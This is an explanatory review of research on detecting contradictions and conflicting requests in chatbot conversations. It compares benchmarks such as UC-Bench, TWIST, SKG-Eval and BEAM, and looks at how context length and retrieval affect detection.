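GPT-5 found 87% of the contradictions in Sato's dialogues, while the newer GPT-5.5 found 11% of the implicit conflicts in UC-Bench. The tasks are very different, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a decline in ability, but no study has run the same model on both tests.

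Most of Sato's contradictions involve two statements about the same thing. The chatbot is asked directly about something the speaker has just mentioned, and its answer is either consistent with that statement or not. In the example of the family trip, by contrast, nobody says that the activities must be suitable for children or that the jazz show isn't. The model has to infer both before it can compare them.

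Wang and colleagues found signs that models fail at this step. They recorded the reason for each conflict and checked whether it appeared in the reasoning of four models. When it didn't, the models often labelled the turn as normal. The models may have overlooked the conflict, but a model that had considered the request and found it acceptable might not have mentioned a conflict either.

Conflicting statements also differ from conflicting requests. If a speaker claims both to do ballet and never to have done it, one of the claims is false. A request can't be false, and people can change what they want. Chatbots usually do well to follow the latest instruction, so a model has good reason to treat a new request as adding to the plan or changing it.

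Differences in how the tests were built widen the gap. UC-Bench's annotators tried to write conflicts that looked like ordinary requests, whereas nobody tried to disguise the chatbot contradictions in Sato and colleagues' data. Sato and colleagues also removed many doubtful replies. The answer format matters too, since a model that detects some tension in a UC-Bench request can still choose "normal dialogue" or "explicit revision", while GPT-5 only had to answer whether there was a contradiction.

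### When a "conflict" is a reasonable request

Some of UC-Bench's conflicts may not be conflicts. For example, parents on a weekend trip could have dinner and go to a jazz show while a grandparent or babysitter looks after the children. The user may have meant this from the start and seen no need to explain it, or they may have forgotten the children's bedtime or expect the children to come along. The conversation doesn't show which is true.

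Before training, Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning included the point that the activities might not suit children. The model still labelled the request as normal, partly because the user had written "also add" and the family could make suitable arrangements. UC-Bench counts this as a mistake, but many people would find the reasoning sensible. After training, the model's reasoning was that the new activities were for adults, the trip was for a family, and the two were incompatible.

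Another of Wang and colleagues' examples has the same difficulty. A user wants a plain-language text for parents and then asks for quantitative indicators and research hypotheses. Wang and colleagues treat this as a possible shift towards expert readers, but the user might want the text to explain the research to parents, which a good writer could do in plain language.

Some evidence suggests that people can apply the categories consistently. Two reviewers independently labelled 100 of the synthetic training examples, and their labels matched the intended ones 93% and 95% of the time. For the conflicts in UC-Bench, the reviewers judged whether a turn fitted the category its writer had intended, so they already knew what to look for. Neither check shows whether the user would have considered the request a conflict. Only the user could confirm that, and the turns that annotators wrote had no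 real user.

For a chatbot, the label may matter less than the reply. The chatbot could add the dinner and the jazz show to the itinerary and ask whether the children are coming or need a babysitter. That reply would work under any of the interpretations, and answering it would take the user a few seconds. Refusing to continue until the user resolved the "conflict" would be annoying if they had already arranged a babysitter, and adding a late-night show without comment could spoil the trip if they hadn't. A fairer test would use real conversations and ask users afterwards whether they had wanted the chatbot to ask a question. Their answers would also show how often it should ask one.

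## How length and available context change accuracy

A conversation doesn't have to be long for a detector to miss a conflict. The dialogues in UC-Bench average about three exchanges, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested could read all of them, yet they missed most of the implicit conflicts. Long conversations add further difficulties, which depend on three variables:

- **The number of turns.** Each new turn can contradict any earlier one, and gives the detector another chance to raise a false alarm.
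- **The distance between the conflicting statements.** They may be one turn apart or hundreds.
- **The available context.** The detector may receive the whole history, the last few turns, or passages that a search has picked out.

The Lisbon conversation has eight turns. The claim to have lived in Lisbon is in turn 2, and the remark about never having been to Portugal is in turn 8. Adding a hundred turns of small talk before turn 1 would make the conversation longer without moving the two statements apart. Adding the same small talk between turns 2 and 8 would make the conversation longer and also move the statements further apart. A detector that receives only the last four turns can't find the contradiction in any of these versions.

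### More turns mean more pairs

Suppose a detector compares every pair of turns by one speaker. A speaker with n turns has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the comparisons. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the detector wrongly reports a conflict in 0.1% of consistent pairs.

| Turns by one speaker | Pairs | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
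| 5 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 45 |

For a detector to average only one false alarm in the longest conversation, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.002% per comparison. Checking each turn as it arrives doesn't help, because the detector has still made the same comparisons by the end.

Searching for relevant earlier turns first reduces the number of comparisons. If the detector compares each turn with only the five most similar earlier ones, 300 turns give fewer than 1,500 pairs and about 1.5 false alarms at the same false-alarm rate. But that rate would probably rise, because similar statements are easier to mistake for contradictory ones. The detector would also miss any conflict with a turn that the search left out.

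Some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are considered together. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) gives the example of a family that always spends its winter holidays in the tropics, skis every winter, and takes only one holiday a year. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't, unless the family lives near a ski slope. Three hundred statements contain about 4.5 million groups of three, too many to check separately.

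A detector can avoid these comparisons by reading the whole conversation in one prompt, but it may then list too few errors if asked for all of them. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that the number of errors a judge lists levels off as the text gets longer. For 100,000-word stories, the judge was therefore asked to report only the errors in the last four chapters. Asking about one target turn at a time is a similar solution for dialogue.

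Longer texts also contain more real contradictions. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) followed simulated stories for 20 steps and found that stopping after 10 would have missed 37% of the contradictions for one group of models and 56% for another. An even spread would have given 50%, so these figures don't show that contradictions become much more frequent later on.

### Does distance matter?

The distance between conflicting statements varies with the type of error. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that contradictions about geography in generated stories were on average 31% of the story's length away from the original fact, while confusions of narrative perspective were only 5% away. A detector that reads only recent text would do much better on errors of perspective.

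When a model can read both statements, the distance between them seems to matter less. Gokul and colleagues placed two contradictory documents near each other or far apart in a larger set, and tested models from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. Most did about as well or slightly better when the documents were far apart. With a simple prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 18.8 percentage points higher when they were far apart, but the difference was only 0.7 points when it was told to reason step by step.

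Contradictions within a single document were the hardest to find. The best accuracy on these was about 46%, compared with 89% for pairs of documents. A separate document that asserts the opposite may be more conspicuous than a passage added to an existing one, so this gap doesn't mean that contradictions are harder to find when the conflicting statements are close together.

The 2026 study of long stories found a similar pattern over much greater distances. It planted pairs of explicitly contradictory statements up to about 101,000 words apart, and neither the distance between the statements nor the length of the story predicted whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the contradiction. The result doesn't extend to subtle contradictions, where a model has to infer that two statements are connected.

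Distance matters much more when the detector receives only part of the history. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) examined 327 turns that contained evidence for questions about long chats. Half were at least 380 turns from the end of the conversation, and a tenth were at least 989. A window of the last 100 turns would have left out most of this evidence. One search method found 217 of the 327 turns, but only 188 remained among the 60 candidates it kept for each question.

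### Misunderstandings in Ubuntu chats

In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to miss problems that came later in a conversation. They used 200 real chats, averaging about 40 turns, in which one person helps another with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Annotators marked each stretch where the conversation faltered because the two people wrongly assumed they shared some knowledge.

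In one chat, a helper suggests that the other person "try" a command, and that person types "try" as part of it. An error message reveals the mistake seven turns later. GPT-4o marked the right part of the conversation but gave the wrong cause.

GPT-4o received each whole conversation, with explanations of technical terms, and had to list the misunderstandings. The misunderstandings it detected began on average 35.2% of the way through the conversation, compared with 49.6% for those it missed. The difference was statistically significant, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude that models have trouble taking longer context into account.

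That is plausible, and GPT-3.5 had also failed to recall earlier statements in the 2023 test. But relative position is a poor measure of context, since the halfway point could be turn 10 of one chat and turn 50 of another. It also shows only where a misunderstanding surfaced, not how far back its cause was. The later cases may have been harder for other reasons, such as fewer explicit requests for clarification, which appeared in 77% of the detected misunderstandings and 65% of the missed ones.

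The task was also difficult for people. Scoring one annotator against another gave F1 scores of 0.44 to 0.66, and GPT-4o scored 0.51. Its main weakness was false alarms, since only 42% of the stretches it listed matched a misunderstanding that the annotators had marked. These scores don't measure contradiction detection directly, because two people can misunderstand each other without either saying anything inconsistent.

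### TWIST: the same messages with different amounts of context

In TWIST, Panda tested the effect of available context more directly by giving models the same 161 draft messages and varying how much of the conversation record they received. The model had to decide whether sending the draft would contradict what the recipient had said, and cite the relevant turns. The records were ten synthetic conversations of 369 to 689 turns from LoCoMo, an existing collection of long chats.

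The drafts fall into three groups:

- **38 contradict the record.** One wishes someone luck in next week's marathon, although that person has injured a knee.
- **61 agree with it.**
- **62 are hard negatives.** Some praise a person for "still" being committed to a plan that they have indeed kept. Others ask whether something has changed, which isn't a claim that it has.

Each model received the draft under four conditions: alone, with passages found by search, with the whole dated transcript, and with just the turns that the answer key cites as evidence. Each cell shows recall on the contradictory drafts, followed by specificity on the hard negatives.

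| Available context | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 71% / 90% | 34% / 95% | 3% / 100% |
| Retrieved passages | 97% / 57% | 92% / 74% | 76% / 84% |
| Whole transcript | 95% / 37% | 95% / 92% | 92% / 90% |
| Exact evidence | 100% / 42% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 87% |

Panda doesn't give the exact versions of Claude and Gemini that produced these scores. GPT-4o was released in 2024.

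Claude and Gemini best balanced catching contradictions against avoiding false alarms when given the whole transcript. Gemini missed nearly a quarter of the contradictions when given retrieved passages but none when given the exact evidence, which suggests that the search often failed to find the right turn. With the whole transcript instead of retrieved passages, Claude's recall hardly changed, but its false alarm rate on hard negatives fell from 26% to 8%. The share of contradictions that it both flagged and supported with a correct citation rose from 50% to 84%.

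More surprisingly, when given the exact evidence, Claude found every contradiction but also flagged half of the hard negatives. A sentence about someone's difficulties can make praise for their commitment look mistaken until the rest of the conversation shows that they carried on. Even with the right sentence, a detector may therefore need the surrounding turns to interpret it.

GPT-4o, by contrast, flagged at least 43% of the hard negatives whenever it had any part of the record, and 63% when it had the whole transcript. It also flagged 71% of the contradictory drafts without seeing the record at all, so it must have been reacting partly to their wording. Some of its high recall in the other conditions may have the same cause.

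Panda split the items by conversation length, at 620 turns. With retrieved passages, Gemini found 21 of 25 contradictory drafts (84%) in the shorter conversations and 8 of 13 (62%) in the longer ones. With the whole transcript, Claude's recall was 92% for the shorter conversations and 100% for the longer ones. These results fit the idea that retrieval gets harder as conversations grow, but the sample is small. If length made no difference, Gemini's recall would still fall at least this much about 13% of the time. The comparison also provides little evidence about short conversations, because even the shortest had 369 turns.

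The contradictions that remained in the test were unusually clear, so models would probably do worse on ones that depend on hints. Panda started with 74 contradictory drafts, but the two annotators, one of whom was Panda, both accepted only 36. The others often failed because the cited evidence didn't state the relevant fact clearly enough. After a discussion that Panda led, the annotators removed 36 of the 74. Agreement was 0.57 on all 200 original items and 0.85 on the final set.

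Panda also has a commercial interest in the results, since the test included MindTwin's product. That product left 98% of the hard negatives unflagged but found only 42% of the contradictions. TWIST's emphasis on avoiding false alarms suits it, but the results do little to promote it, and Panda has published the test items and each system's answers so that others can check the results.

### SKG-Eval: a graph of earlier claims

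In SKG-Eval (May 2026), Shil and Samui argue that LLM judges lose track of long dialogues and that an explicit record of earlier claims works better. A language model extracts the claims, but fixed rules look for contradictions:

1. The model turns the factual statements in a turn into triples, such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism). It also marks whether each is a statement, advice or a hypothesis, and whether several answers could be true at once.
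2. A program adds the triples to a graph and merges subjects whose names are close enough in meaning.
3. The program compares new claims with earlier ones that share a subject or object.

These are the main rules:

| Rule | When it reports a conflict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Only one claim contains a negation, and their objects are similar | 0.95 |
| Opposites | The relations are on a list of opposites, such as "increases" and "decreases" | 0.88 |
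| Numbers | Similar claims give different numbers, such as three dogs and one dog | 0.92 |
| Single answer | Two claims give different answers where only one can be true, such as a birthplace | Depends on how different the answers are |
| Drift | The relations are similar but the objects only partly match | 0.45 or more |

In Shil and Samui's example, a chatbot first says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, then says in turn 4 that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The program treats "metabolism" and "metabolic rate" as similar, and only the second claim contains a negation, so the first rule applies. The turn's score for logical coherence drops to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and its overall score can't exceed 0.40. The program also reports the two claims and the rule, so a person can check the verdict.

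The same example shows that the drift rule can penalize a turn that contradicts nothing. When the chatbot says in turn 3 that carbohydrates are the preferred source of fuel, the rule lowers logical coherence to 0.55. Because this is below the method's threshold of 0.60, it should also limit the overall score to 0.40 and fail the turn, but Shil and Samui describe the turn as passing.

SKG-Eval would probably miss the self-contradiction in the Lisbon conversation. It compares only claims that have something in common, and it ignores pronouns when looking for a match. Both of the chatbot's claims have "I" as their subject, and their objects, Portugal and Lisbon, are separate nodes in the graph. The program would therefore compare the claims only if the extraction step had replaced "I" with a name.

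In another example, a user launching a coffee brand asks the chatbot to change the brand's slogan from one about energy to one about relaxing. Because the request contains the word "change", the program leaves the old slogan out of the comparison for that turn. Other words that signal a revision include "replace", "update", "switch" and "instead". The program would miss a revision that contains no such word, such as "Make it Saturday" after a request for Friday. It would also miss a chatbot's own correction, such as "I was wrong earlier, I did live here once", because it looks for these words in the user's message.

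Shil and Samui compared the method with two GPT-4o judges, one with the conversation history and one without, and with three other evaluators: DeepEval running on GPT-4o, LLM-Eval, and ECoh, a small model trained to judge coherence. The table shows the rank correlations between three of these and people's ratings of whole conversations. MT-Bench has short conversations and MultiChallenge longer ones.

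| Evaluator | MT-Bench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without history | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o with history | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| SKG-Eval | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Dialogue history clearly helped GPT-4o, but SKG-Eval did even better. However, the human raters were told to emphasise long-range consistency and the severity of contradictions, which SKG-Eval measures directly, while the GPT-4o judges gave a single rating for general quality. A judge prompted only about contradictions might have come closer to the human ratings. Both judges in the table ran on GPT-4o, so these results are little evidence about newer models.

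The SKG-Eval paper also reports an average F1 of 80% for detecting contradictions and drift, compared with 60% for GPT-4o with the conversation history. The test has only six conversation scripts, most of them written to trigger one of SKG-Eval's rules, so it shows that the rules work on the cases they were designed for.

The SKG-Eval paper has weaker evidence on length. It divides the MultiChallenge conversations into five groups, from 2–5 turns to more than 30, and reports that the other evaluators got worse as conversations grew while SKG-Eval stayed stable. It shows this only in a chart, without giving the scores or the number of conversations in each group. The result may be right for GPT-4o, and it doesn't conflict with TWIST, where GPT-4o also handled long transcripts badly while Claude and Gemini handled them well.

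### Memory benchmarks

Other researchers test chatbots by asking them questions about long conversations. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, built BEAM from 100 generated conversations between a user and an assistant. The conversations range from 100,000 to 10 million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Some questions concern information that the user later updated. Others test whether the chatbot can detect and reconcile statements that contradict each other.

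Tavakoli and colleagues gave four models either the whole conversation history or five passages found by search. They also tested their own method, LIGHT, which combines search with recent turns and a running set of notes. The table shows the published scores averaged across the four models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Length in tokens | Updates: whole history | Updates: search | Updates: LIGHT | Contradictions: all three methods |
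|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.02–0.03 |
| 500,000 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.02–0.03 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.02–0.04 |
| 10 million | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.01–0.02 |

With the whole history, scores on updated information fell steadily as the conversations grew. Part of this decline comes from missing text, because models received only the most recent part of any conversation that exceeded their limit. Qwen2.5-32B could read only 128,000 tokens, and no model could read 10 million. Scores with search showed no such decline. Adding notes to search helped at some lengths and hurt at others.

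The contradiction scores are of almost no use for judging the effect of length, because they were already close to zero at 100,000 tokens. The four models, which included GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also small or older models even in 2025.

Newer results on the same benchmark are far better. *MemStrata* (2026) used a Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion parameters on conversations of up to about a million tokens. The model scored 0.74 on contradictions with ordinary search and 0.79 with MemStrata's own memory system. That gap is only about one and a half of the 30 questions, so it could easily be chance. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be chance, so BEAM's near-zero scores no longer describe what models can do. The improvement could come from the newer model, different instructions, a different grader, or a combination of these.

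Length still causes problems for some newer models. In *MemOps* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's main score fell from 0.92 in the "Adjacent" setting to 0.79 in the "Long Context" setting, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 0.85 to 0.66. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) tested a different kind of task, detecting signs of depression, and found that accuracy dropped to about 50–53% once the input exceeded roughly 70,000 tokens. GPT-5's precision remained at 95%, which suggests that it mostly missed cases instead of raising false alarms. The older tendency of models to overlook information in the middle of a long text had largely disappeared.

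Memory scores are an imperfect measure of error detection. A question about someone's job gives the model a topic to search for, while a detector has to identify, without that cue, that a remark about work conflicts with something said months earlier. Grading can also be unreliable. Panda cites an audit of LoCoMo that found mistakes in 6.4% of the reference answers, and a commonly used LLM judge that accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

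### Choosing what to give the detector

Giving the model the whole transcript is a good starting point for detecting contradictions in conversations of up to several hundred turns, if the model handles that length well. In TWIST, Claude and Gemini had high recall and few false alarms with the whole transcript. GPT-4o's results show why developers should first test their chosen model on hard negatives as well as contradictions. Providing the whole history and asking about one target turn is also better than asking for every contradiction in the conversation.

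Errors other than contradictions usually take less context to detect. A few earlier turns may be enough to show what "it" refers to in a factual claim or that a piece of advice makes no sense. As Finch and colleagues suggested in 2023, a short window can also be enough to detect problems such as ignoring the user, but it would hide many contradictions.

Retrieval makes more sense when the history is too long for the model, or when rereading it for every turn would cost too much. The search should favour recall, because the detector can reject an irrelevant passage but can't use one it never receives. Each passage should come with its date, its speaker and some of the surrounding turns. Claude raised false alarms when given the exact evidence, which shows the risk of supplying even the right sentences in isolation.

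A list of claims is most useful when a system has to monitor a very long conversation continuously. The system doesn't have to reread everything, and a person can inspect the list. In Shil and Samui's comparison, checking 1,000 turns cost $0.71 with SKG-Eval and $27.10 with GPT-4o reading the history. But extraction can lose the meaning of a claim, and GPT-5 did far worse with VISTA when VISTA's checking steps had only the stored claims without the dialogue.

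The list therefore works better as an index to the conversation than as a replacement for it. It should cover what both speakers say, because a list of only the chatbot's claims would omit Dana's remark about coffee. Each entry should point to its original turn and record any later revision. When a new turn seems to conflict with an entry, the detector can read the relevant part of the conversation before flagging a contradiction.
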